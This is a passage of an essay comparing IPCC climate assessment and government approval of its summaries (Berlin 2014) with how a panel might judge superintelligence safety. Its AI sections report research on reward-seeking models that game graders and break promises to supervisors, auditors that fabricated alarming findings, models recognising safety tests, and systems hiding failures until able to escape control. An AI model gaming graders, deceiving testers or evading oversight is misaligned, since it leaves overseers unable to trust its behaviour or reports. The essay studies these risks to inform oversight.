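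Even these figures hold only if the trials resemble the future case. Researchers may learn little more from a thousand versions of one question than from a single version, and a system that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. Nobody has run any trials on a superintelligence, so unless results from weaker systems apply to it, *n* is zero and the rule gives no bound.

We can show that something is safe by calculation as well as by counting trials. Engineers approve a bridge by calculating the load it can bear, and a good theory of AI systems might allow similar calculations. Attributing the warming to humans also involved showing an absence, since the IPCC had to rule out the sun, volcanoes and natural fluctuations as the main cause.

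But those were a few known candidates with different fingerprints. To explain the warming, an unknown natural cause would have had to produce the same pattern as greenhouse gases, and scientists would also have had to explain why the gases had not had their expected effect. However, a way of losing control that becomes possible only in a more capable AI system might leave no trace in data on weaker ones. To rule it out, researchers would need a theory that also covered failures nobody had thought of.

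### A series of graded statements

An AI panel could best follow the IPCC's example by publishing a series of graded statements as researchers study each generation of AI systems. The panel might at first find little evidence on whether a method prevents deception. After the next generation, it might write that the balance of evidence suggests the method reduces deception, and later that the method very likely prevents most of it. Governments could see whether confidence was rising, and a drop from one report to the next would be an early warning. The series would also make it harder for a company to claim that a single impressive result had settled the matter.

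A panel on superintelligence should be stricter than the IPCC about keeping its claim the same from one report to the next. Otherwise it could move from "very likely prevents most deception" to "unequivocally reduces deception", and readers would think the case for safety had become stronger when the panel had only made a weaker claim. Climate scientists also studied the same planet for all six reports, so each decade of data added to the last, whereas a new generation of AI may differ enough from the previous one that some of the earlier evidence no longer applies.

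The panel could deal with this by giving two ratings each time, one for the systems it had studied and one for the next generation. Governments might then relax a prohibition in stages, allowing somewhat more capable systems when the second rating was high enough and stopping when it fell. This would be more cautious than waiting for one verdict on superintelligence. But at each stage governments would be relying on the second rating, which the panel would have given without observing the next generation.

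## Climate projections checked against what happened

Governments rely on computer models to plan for a climate that nobody has observed. They have fairly good grounds for this, because scientists have published projections of global warming since 1970 and many are now old enough to check. AI researchers also make forecasts, but mostly about how capable their systems will become. They have much less of a record of forecasting how safely those systems will behave.

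### Scenarios, projections and predictions

The IPCC distinguishes between scenarios, projections and predictions. A scenario is a consistent story about what people might do in the coming decades, such as how fast populations grow and how much coal they burn. A projection is a calculation of how the climate would respond if that story came true. A prediction is an estimate of what will actually happen, like the ten-year forecasts that Wolfgang Müller asked the IPCC to use in its 2021 report.

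That report had five main scenarios. The IPCC's best estimate of warming since 1850–1900 for the last two decades of this century was 1.4°C with very low emissions and 4.4°C with very high emissions. Each estimate has its own "very likely" range, which runs from 3.3 to 5.7°C for very high emissions, but that rating applies only if emissions follow the scenario. The IPCC gave the scenarios no probabilities, because emissions depend on choices that governments have yet to make, partly in response to the IPCC's own reports. If the IPCC announced that very high emissions were 80% likely, for example, governments could become alarmed and cut emissions, which would make the forecast wrong.

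Stephen Schneider, the climatologist who sat in the Madrid drafting group, objected to this practice, arguing that readers who get no probabilities will make up their own, usually with less knowledge than the experts. The IPCC moved slightly towards this view in 2021, when it noted that the highest-emission scenarios looked unlikely after recent changes in the energy industry.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for scientists to agree on a prediction, that "it will be done safely". A panel that followed the IPCC would instead offer a projection that people will keep control of a system if its developer trains it by a specified method, runs specified tests and limits access in specified ways. The governments that would have to enforce these conditions would judge whether a developer would really meet them. A projection could also be checked more fairly afterwards, since nobody could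 blame the scientists if the developer had skipped the tests.

### Physics and past climates

Climate models start from physics that scientists had settled long before global warming became a concern. Energy is conserved, and carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation by an amount measurable in a laboratory. A modern model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and calculates, step by step, how heat, air and water move between them. Most clouds are smaller than the boxes, so modellers approximate them with formulas and tune the numbers in those formulas until the model behaves realistically.

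Because of this tuning, a model that matches 20th-century temperatures hasn't necessarily passed a test. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, warn that such "hindcasts" are not always independent of the tuning. A chart NASA published with its account of their study separates hindcasts from forecasts. The modellers already knew how greenhouse gases and other influences had changed before 2000, but they had to forecast the changes in later years.

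Past climates are a harder test, since modellers don't usually tune their models to them. Evidence such as ocean sediments and ice cores suggests that at the coldest point of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the planet was roughly 5 to 7°C colder than before industrialisation. A model given the ice sheets and low carbon dioxide of that time should produce about the same cooling. When researchers ran CESM2, a recent American model, under those conditions, it cooled by more than 11°C, which suggests that it responds too strongly to carbon dioxide.

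### Seventeen old projections

The most convincing test of a climate projection is to compare it with what happens after it is published. Hausfather and colleagues searched the literature for projections that gave both future temperatures and the conditions they were based on, including at least the carbon dioxide level. They found 14 in 11 papers from 1970 to 1993 and added three from the first three IPCC assessments. They compared each projection with five temperature records, from the year it was published to 2017 or the end of the projection. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

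Ten of the seventeen projections matched the warming that occurred. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little. But a modeller who gets the physics right can still get the temperature wrong by misjudging how much people will emit.

To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues looked at how much warming each model produced for a given "forcing". Forcing is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre.

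implied sensitivity = 3.7 × (change in temperature) ÷ (change in forcing)

A doubling of carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, so dividing warming by forcing and multiplying by 3.7 gives roughly the warming expected by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. Suppose a modeller expected a forcing of 2 watts per square metre and a warming of 1°C, but the real forcing was 1.5 watts and the world warmed by 0.75°C. The temperature forecast was a third too high, but both pairs of numbers give 1.85°C for a doubling, so the modeller was right about how much warming a given forcing produces.

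On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. The best known is the projection NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. His middle scenario overestimated the later warming by about 54%, and critics still cite it as a failure. The forcing in that scenario also rose 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons (a group of gases that includes CFCs). Correcting for this accounts for much of the error, but the model still looks about a fifth too sensitive, which is within the uncertainty.

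J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched later temperatures almost perfectly, but it failed once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for the forcing. Like several others at the time, Mitchell assumed that the atmosphere would respond to forcing at once, which made the projected warming too large because the oceans absorb heat and delay the warming. These early projections also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the projected warming too small. An AI safety method could likewise pass its tests because its errors happened to offset each other, and a panel that looked only at the results would not detect this.

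The record is still impressive. In the early 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so anyone who extended the trend would have got the direction wrong. RealClimate, whose contributors include one of the study's authors, concludes that current models are probably "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". But the study tested only projections of the planet's average temperature, not of rainfall or ice sheets. Such testing also takes a long time. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of temperatures were too few to judge it.

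### Models that ran too hot

Despite the good record of past projections, not every new model was trustworthy. Shortly before the IPCC's 2021 report, modelling groups around the world delivered their latest results, and some showed surprisingly high warming. Scientists compare models by their climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's 2013 report had put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, but in about a fifth of the new models it was 5°C or more, according to Zeke Hausfather's *The “hot model” problem* in Climate Foresight. Researchers have attributed these high values to the way the models represent clouds and aerosols, according to *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024).

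Until 2021, the IPCC treated climate models more or less as equals and used their average and spread. *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) lists the evidence the IPCC used instead in 2021: past climates, measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat, and models of individual physical processes. These lines of evidence have different weaknesses. For example, estimates of ice-age temperatures may be wrong, but a modeller's mistake about today's clouds would not be the cause.

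Together they allowed the IPCC to narrow the range it had given in 2013. Its best estimate of climate sensitivity was now 3°C, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C. The hottest models had sensitivities above 5°C. The IPCC then used the assessed sensitivity and observed warming to adjust its global temperature projections.

This solution left a problem for people who study floods or harvests, because they need daily weather for particular places, which only the models can supply. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, by some of the scientists who raised the issue in *Nature*, proposes ways for these researchers to avoid giving the hot models too much weight. As an example of what can go wrong otherwise, Climate Foresight describes a study that projected a mass extinction in the oceans based on 18°C of warming by 2300, which other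 scientists consider extremely unlikely.

Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) disagreed in a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*, which argued for keeping these models in impact studies. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* also defends using them to explore what would happen if the climate turned out to be very sensitive. Both sides can be right, because a hot model is a poor guide to the most likely future but may be a useful guide to a bad one. A panel on superintelligence would mostly care about bad outcomes, so it should be slow to discard a pessimistic result just because other evidence makes it improbable.

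### Forecasting what AI can do

AI's nearest equivalent to climate physics is probably the scaling law, a regularity that researchers found by experiment. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its average error, *L*, falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, *C*, to train it:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*⁻ᵇ + *c*

Researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from small models and then use them to predict the error of a large one. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error in this way, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, before the final error was known.

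Forecasts of what systems can do have a worse record. OpenAI also described a reasoning test on which larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In August 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of how AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13%, and it solved 50%. More recently, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier pace, so extending the earlier trend would have underestimated their progress.

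A panel could use a forecast of capability to estimate when a system might become dangerous, but not whether people will keep control of it. To judge that, the panel would need to know how training affects a system's goals, which scaling laws do not describe. Scaling laws are also only curves fitted to data, whereas physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that alignment researchers lack even the right concepts. If so, AI safety is at an earlier stage than climate science was in 1970. Betley suggests describing a model by its "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside it that influence its actions and can gain or lose influence during training.

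### Models with planted flaws

AI researchers have no earlier superintelligences to study, but they can build "model organisms", which are models with flaws the researchers chose. These partly serve the purpose that past climates serve for climatologists, because the researchers already know the flaws and can check whether a method finds them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, used them to check a new measurement. The study concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it to make highly scored attempts more likely. An automated grader usually gives the scores. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to seek high scores from the grader, which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave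 identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

To tell them apart, the researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another, and in the second set these preferences are swapped. If the model's style changes to match the grader's supposed taste, it is following the grader. The researchers avoid stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise this as a test and choose the answer that makes them look good.

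They first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other kinds of task, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers think they had trained that version too weakly, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

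Tests with planted flaws have shown that other methods are weaker than they look. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the automated auditing systems that developers use largely failed against models hardened to resist them. Rosu and Wang trained better auditors, but in their first two attempts the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions they hadn't established.

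Tests with planted flaws only show whether a method can find flaws that somebody has already imagined. A method that finds them all could still miss the kind of flaw that matters in a superintelligence. The ice-age test doesn't have this limitation. Nobody designed the ice age, so the test can expose errors that climatologists never thought of.

### How traits spread during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied their method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, the snapshots' behavior changed comparatively little.

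The clearest result comes from a task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needs that tool to finish its work. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time if the invented documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap caused by beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

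Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase in future models as developers use more reinforcement learning. Forecasts about safety are still rare, but this one has no number or date. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and on two of the four main coding evaluations the increase was small or uncertain. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such increase. This was one course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does show that a useful theory would have to predict which training runs make a model seek reward.

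Several groups are working on such theories. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation that biologists use to describe natural selection. If the way of measuring a trait stays fixed, the equation is:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(*w*, *s*)

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, *w* is the factor by which one training step changes the probability of that answer, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step makes each of those 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1, and the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60%. This happens even if nobody rewards flattery itself, as long as flattering answers tend to score well.

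Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small model that answered arithmetic questions with a hint from a user. They rewarded only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The equation tracked the change closely, but calculating *w* requires the model from both before and after the training step, so the researchers were explaining a change that had already happened rather than predicting it.

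*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, goes further. It sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This is plausible because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, pleasing the grader scores well in many environments. If the hypothesis is right, developers cannot count on more varied training to eliminate reward-seeking.

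*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a true advance forecast. The researchers trained small models on puzzles in which the right move was rare, and each run learned the move everywhere or not at all. They could tell beforehand which runs were likely to learn it by calculating how many groups of attempts would include a success with that move. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning it.

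| Work | What it predicts | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues | More reinforcement learning will increase reward-seeking | Four snapshots of o3, mainly on coding tasks |
| Soubki and colleagues | How a trait's level changes from one snapshot to the next | Simulations and a model with 0.5 billion parameters |
| Apollo Research | Which training pressures make a trait more common | Several training set-ups and models |
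| *Physics of RL* | More varied training makes reward-seeking likelier | A mathematical toy model |
| Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | Which runs will learn a rare action | Puzzle-solving models with 1.3 to 85 million parameters |

The largest of the puzzle-solving models is less than a thousandth the size of gpt-oss-120b. The threshold of 35 also varies with model size and training details, so nobody can assume it holds for a larger system.

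### From existing systems to a superintelligence

Even a theory that worked on every existing system might fail on a superintelligence. Climatologists also extrapolate, but the laws of physics stay the same as the planet warms, and the atmosphere doesn't change its behaviour when someone measures it. An AI system might, because a reward-seeking system that recognises a safety test has a strong incentive to pass it. A more capable system would presumably recognise more tests. Researchers at OpenAI have already studied a model that, by the end of a training run, sometimes reasoned so elaborately about what a test might reward that they could not tell whether it thought it was being tested.

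A system too weak to escape human control gains nothing by trying, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a system that could escape would behave. The first attempt might come from the first system with a real chance of succeeding.

Optimists reply that nobody will jump from today's systems to a superintelligence in one step. If each generation is only somewhat more capable than the last, researchers can predict how it will behave, check the prediction, and stop if it was wrong. Researchers can also study directly whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. To test this, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk.

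The strength of this reply depends on the type of failure. Researchers saw reward-seeking grow over four snapshots of o3, which is how gradual checks ought to work. Sudden changes can be predictable too. In the puzzle experiments, a run learned the rare move everywhere or not at all, but the researchers could still calculate the odds in advance. The reply is weakest for a failure that a system can hide, or has no reason to show until it is powerful enough. Small steps would not reveal that failure any earlier. Researchers could get warning only from a theory of why systems acquire the goals behind it, or from a way to read those goals from a system's internal workings.

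The steps also have to be small in practice. If AI speeds up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, developers may reach the next generation before anyone has finished checking the last one.

### A record of successful predictions

To build a record for AI comparable to the one Hausfather and colleagues examined, developers would start by filing forecasts with a panel before training. Suppose a company has a new method for preventing reward-seeking. It might forecast that its next model will break the promise to the supervisor in 5 to 10% of trials where it believes the grader would reward this, compared with 60 to 80% for a model trained without the method. Outside researchers would then run the trials on both models.

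Companies often change their plans, so each forecast would need to list the conditions it depends on, such as the amount and variety of training, and include a formula for adjusting the forecast if those conditions changed. Hausfather and colleagues applied the same formula to all seventeen projections, including those it made look worse. Without a rule like that, a company could explain away any wrong forecast, much as researchers can always decide afterwards that a model organism was too weakly trained.

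The panel would have to count every forecast, so that companies could not publish only their successes. Some forecasts should contradict the existing trend, as the warming projections of the early 1970s did, because correctly predicting that a trend will continue is weak evidence for a theory. Others should concern sudden changes. In each generation of models, the panel could also include a few with planted flaws, without telling the testers which ones, to check whether the tests still worked on models that were better at recognising tests.

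The forecasts should also have succeeded across jumps in capability at least as large as the one the panel has to judge, because a theory that had worked only for smaller jumps would be weak support for a forecast about a larger one.

AI researchers could build such a record much faster than climatologists did, because they can run a trial thousands of times and don't have to wait decades for a signal to emerge from the weather. But even thirty correct forecasts in a row are compatible, by the rule of three, with a theory that fails up to 10% of the time. A panel would also need the theory to explain why a loss of control could not happen, and a way to check that the theory's assumptions still held for the new system.

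## Government approval line by line in Berlin, 2014

Even if a panel's scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, an IPCC-style summary could not include that finding until governments had agreed on the wording. The IPCC's member governments do this at approval sessions. In April 2014 they met in Berlin to approve the Summary for Policymakers of Working Group III's report on mitigation, and deleted figures and text that the authors considered accurate and important.

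### How governments approve a summary

IPCC rules distinguish approval from acceptance. Governments accept the full report as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account, without discussing each line. They approve the roughly thirty-page summary line by line.

At the session, staff project the draft onto a screen one sentence at a time. Delegates object or propose changes, and the authors say whether the main report supports them. John Broome, a moral philosopher at Oxford who was one of the authors in Berlin, explains in *A philosopher at the IPCC* (2014) that a sentence passes only if the main report supports it and the delegates reach a consensus. The chair then brings down the gavel, and the sentence turns green on the screen.

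When delegates cannot agree, the chair moves the dispute out of the main meeting. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes the two usual ways of doing this. If only a few delegations object, they hold a huddle, an informal conversation with the authors at the back of the room or in a corridor. Larger disputes go to a contact group, which meets in a separate room, sometimes for days. One delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country chair it, and any text the group agrees on goes back to the full meeting. If the dispute continues, a government can have its dissent recorded in a footnote, but most prefer to have it recorded in the minutes, where fewer people will see their names. Governments can also agree to delete the passage.

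The authors' main power is to withhold consent. De Pryck notes that the IPCC would face severe criticism if governments changed a statement without it. But this power protects only the sentences that stay in, so governments can remove an important finding and every remaining sentence will still match the report.

The rules now also address the issue disputed after the 1995 Madrid session. Once governments have accepted a chapter, its authors may change its substance only to match the summary, and they must list the changes in writing.

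Any government can block a sentence, but some are much better able to argue about one. Hughes finds in *The Politics of Approval* that most countries send a single delegate, who cannot attend two contact groups at once. When governments approved the three Working Group summaries of the sixth assessment, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions.

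### The Berlin session

Delegations from 107 countries came to Berlin. Their governments were negotiating the climate agreement they hoped to conclude in Paris the following year, and Broome writes that they treated the summary like a legal document. Late on the fourth of five days, with three-quarters of the text still to approve, one delegation spent several minutes getting "peaking in the first half of the century" changed to "peaking before 2050".

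The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records what happened to some of the most disputed passages.

| Draft | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Burning fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of the growth from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010 |
| Climate change is a "global commons" problem | It has the characteristics of a collective action problem; a footnote gives the other term and says it has no specific legal implications |
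| Scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C cut emissions by 40–70% by 2050 | Kept, with figures for less ambitious scenarios added |
| Ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions in 2010 (from an earlier draft) | Left out, although Germany asked to restore it |
| Figures showing emissions by country income group | Deleted |

Saudi Arabia challenged the fossil fuel sentence. It wanted to remove the words "fossil fuels" and cover four decades instead of one, expecting the share to be lower over the longer period. The IPCC's chairman warned that suppressing facts would be a dereliction of duty. After private talks, the authors produced a sentence covering both periods. The share was much the same in each, so adding the longer period did not weaken the finding.

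### The figures on income groups

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, only developed countries had targets for cutting emissions. Many of them wanted the Paris agreement to cover large developing countries too. The IPCC's grouping of countries could therefore affect which of them would be expected to cut emissions.

The authors had sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. Their figures showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries had risen sharply in the previous decade. They told delegates that researchers often used these groups, and that income was the most important indicator they had assessed for explaining a country's emissions. Opponents feared that negotiators would use the figures against them. The United States had suggested before the session that footnotes tell readers where to look up each group's members, according to the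 Associated Press (2014).

The opponents also had a scientific objection. Third World Resurgence reports that Malaysia and the Philippines led the criticism of the method, which kept each country in one income group for the whole period from 1970 to 2010. The criticism was reasonable, because if countries are classified by their income after decades of growth, a group's emissions will tend to grow fast partly because of which countries were put in it. But this was a reason to explain the method beside the figures or add a second version, not to remove the figures.

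The contact group met for three days. Some countries offered a footnote saying that the groups were only for presenting data, and the authors proposed a version that almost entirely avoided the word "income". Neither satisfied the opponents. On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the session's co-chairs, proposed deleting the figures. The delegates agreed and removed four figures, three based on income groups and one on regions, along with two paragraphs and part of a third.

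The authors then asked for references pointing readers to the deleted figures in the full report. Saudi Arabia objected to that too. The Netherlands suggested a footnote recording its objection to the deletion and listing the figures. At about 4:15 a.m., the delegates broke off to look for a compromise. Brazil proposed noting in the main report that income groups were scientifically relevant but not necessarily relevant to policy. None of these proposals succeeded, and the references were also deleted.

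Broome calls this censorship. The figures remained in the main report and in its longer Technical Summary, which governments do not approve line by line. But a minister who read only the approved summary would not have known they existed.

### The text on international cooperation

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, shared responsibility for the section on international cooperation. Stavins (2014), in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken*, reproduces a letter of complaint to the session's co-chairs. The delegates reached the section at about 10 p.m. on Friday and sent it to a contact group, which had two hours to produce an acceptable text. The group deleted almost 75% of the draft, including nearly all the explanations and examples. Sometimes one or two countries were enough to get a sentence removed.

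Several of the delegates in the room, and perhaps most, were also negotiators in the UN climate talks. They were asked to approve an assessment of research on agreements that they or their colleagues had negotiated, which Stavins calls an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". He blames the procedure rather than any particular country, since nearly all the delegates behaved the same way.

Hughes reproduces a comment on the draft in which a government, apparently from a developing country, asked the authors to delete a phrase saying that the Kyoto Protocol did not directly regulate the fast-growing emissions of developing countries. The approved summary says that the protocol "offers lessons" on participation and environmental effectiveness, among other things, but does not state them.

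The co-chairs defended the result in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), noting that the authors had agreed to the approved text and that the chapters and Technical Summary were unchanged. In a follow-up post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, Stavins added that governments had only deleted text from the section. He also acknowledged that approval gives the IPCC political credibility and makes governments pay attention to the science.

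Other participants continued the argument in *Science* that July. David Victor and two other authors published the deleted material on country groups. Victor told National Geographic (2014) that intergovernmental bodies that need consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics", and he saw no way to fix this. He and his colleagues wanted readers to pay more attention to the chapters and the Technical Summary.

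Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the report, disagreed. According to SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*, they argued that shielding the summary from governments would make it less relevant to policy, and that government approval distinguishes the IPCC from the many other producers of technical reports. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier. According to Carbon Brief, Edenhofer said the approved summary was still scientifically credible.

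Edenhofer was right about the sentences that remained, but Victor and Stavins were complaining about the deletions. Governments can usually agree on a description of the atmosphere, and in 2021 they strengthened the sentence on human influence. They find it much harder to approve text that might be used to hold them responsible. An assessment of superintelligence would contain a lot of such text, because it would have to discuss particular companies and the governments that supervise them.

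### The authors' threats

Delegates nearly deleted Broome's own section, on ethics. They had spent three days arguing over it, partly about whether to mention a right to development. One told the authors not to stray far from his delegation's wording, because the delegation was already close to deleting the whole section. The authors replied that if that happened, they would no longer be authors of the summary and could say what they liked to the press. They added that the deletion would embarrass whoever made it, since the IPCC had made a great show of including ethics. This seemed to calm the delegates, and the full meeting later approved the section within minutes.

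Later that year, governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of all three Working Groups. In Broome's account, quoted by De Pryck, the authors made a stronger threat this time, to resign, and the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative". They reached agreement the next day.

Broome thinks a joint threat might have saved the income figures too, but it was half past four in the morning, the authors were scattered around the room, and some were barely awake. People writing a superintelligence assessment could prepare better by agreeing before the session which findings they would resign over. Their list should include any warning that could change the overall verdict.

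They would also have to watch for vague wording. Broome (2025) recalls in *Philosophy protects the climate* that some authors preferred long sentences with many caveats, which made it easier to get governments to agree. Such wording would be dangerous in a safety finding. The United States and China might both approve "adequate human oversight" while one meant that a person had to authorise every important action and the other meant an annual inspection.

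### Whether governments stand by the text

Defenders of approval say it gives governments ownership of the findings, so they cannot disown them later. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments had requested, is a good test of this claim. The United States joined the other governments in approving the summary, then had a statement added to the meeting record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. De Pryck writes that at the UN climate talks that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed "welcoming" the report. They worried that others would use it to call for stricter action.

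Approval had some effect. None of the four could change the summary afterwards, and campaign groups have used approved summaries as evidence in court. But the United States showed that a government can approve a text and distance itself from it almost immediately, even under the same president.

Broome also cites the 2014 mitigation summary's statement that monetary measures of climate damage should allow for money being worth more to poor people. The US Environmental Protection Agency made no such adjustment when it estimated the damage from emissions in 2023, and it valued American lives 35 times as highly as Bangladeshi ones. Broome considers this a failure to honour a national commitment. That seems too strong, since the IPCC's rules describe its summaries as policy-neutral. If approving a summary did commit governments to particular methods, they would probably delete even more.

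In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC. The panel's rules count every member of the United Nations as a member, so in practice the US government stops taking part and paying. The following month, the United States also voted against appointing the UN AI panel's experts.

### Approving a finding about superintelligence

If governments approved a summary on superintelligence in the same way, the United States and China would be judging a question in which they have a stake. Both host leading AI developers, and both might want the economic and military advantages of building superintelligence first. Stavins's complaint about the Berlin delegates, who were protecting negotiating positions, would apply with more force because these two governments would also be protecting companies and perhaps their own military programmes.

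Under the consensus rule, any state could block a finding of safety. Some might doubt the evidence. Others might agree with the scientists but block the finding anyway, because they feared a rival would get to superintelligence first or wanted a share of the technology. If a ban were already in force and could be lifted only after a finding of safety, it would stay in place. That would be a fairly safe failure, although people would lose the benefits of a superintelligence that really was safe.

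Any state could also weaken a finding of danger. Suppose the draft included a graph showing how often each country's most advanced models had deceived their testers. The United States or China could ask to remove the country names, then the graph, and finally the reference to the chapter it came from. In Berlin, many governments fought to keep the income figures, but the two governments that knew most about the AI systems might both want the graph removed.

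The damage would depend on whether a ban already existed. If there were no ban, a weaker warning could help developers carry on. Removing a warning would not by itself lift an existing ban, since that would require a finding of safety, but governments could approve such a finding after deleting the warnings that qualified it. Suppose one paragraph of the draft summary stated that a control method had worked in every test, and the next that it might fail on a system able to recognise tests. If governments deleted the second paragraph, the first would still match the underlying report, and readers might think it certified the method as safe.

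The authors could refuse to let the first paragraph stand alone, but doing so in the middle of the night would take courage. A better rule would make any decision to lift a ban depend on the authors' full finding, including its caveats. Governments could still negotiate a summary, as long as the panel published the authors' draft beside it and marked every deletion. This would reduce the political ownership that Dubash and colleagues value. But governments would still have to decide openly whether to lift the ban, and they could not make the evidence look better by shortening it.

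The two-thirds vote that Morse and colleagues proposed for the UN panel would remove the single-country veto. But an outvoted United States or China could still reject the warning, and a ban would be hard to enforce without both countries.

The same would be true if the United States did not take part. It could not delete anything from the summary, but it also would not have agreed to it.

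## Why the IPCC would not say how much warming is dangerous

Governments can keep findings out of an IPCC summary, but the scientists also decline to answer some questions. The best known is how much warming is dangerous. Governments needed an answer because they had signed a treaty that depends on what "dangerous" means. A panel asked whether superintelligence was safe would face much the same problem.

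### The question and the answer

In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". Under Article 2, they should do so soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to remain secure and for economic development to continue. The negotiators did not specify a temperature or a gas concentration.

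Before the IPCC's third assessment, governments submitted questions for it to answer. The IPCC approved a list of nine at a meeting in Costa Rica in April 1999 (IPCC 2001). The first was what scientific, technical and socio-economic analysis could contribute to determining what counts as dangerous, which implied that somebody else would make the decision.

The IPCC said in 2001 that science could supply essential evidence for deciding what is dangerous, but that such decisions are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes", in which people consider development, equity and sustainability as well as uncertainty and risk. Experts would assess the risks, and decision makers would choose how to manage them.

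The IPCC pointed out that what counts as dangerous varies between regions, depending on the local effects and on how well people can adapt. A rise in sea level that the Netherlands could handle with higher dykes might make a coral atoll uninhabitable. Measurement cannot determine how much weight governments should give the atoll.

The summary of *Climate Change 2001* also describes climate policy as a balance between the risks of doing too little and doing too much. Finding that balance means considering the consequences, their likelihood and "society's attitude towards risk". Scientists can estimate the first two. They could also survey people about which risks they would accept, but a survey could not settle whose answers should count.

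### Policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive

The IPCC describes its reports as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. The formal rule behind this phrase is a sentence in the second paragraph of the principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted in Vienna, under which reports "should be neutral with respect to policy" but may deal objectively with facts that matter for particular policies. The IPCC repeated this sentence in the conflict-of-interest policy it amended in August 2024.

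IPCC authors may describe the consequences of a policy but may not recommend it. In 2014, for example, they could report how far emissions fall by 2050 in scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C, but could not say that governments should make those cuts.

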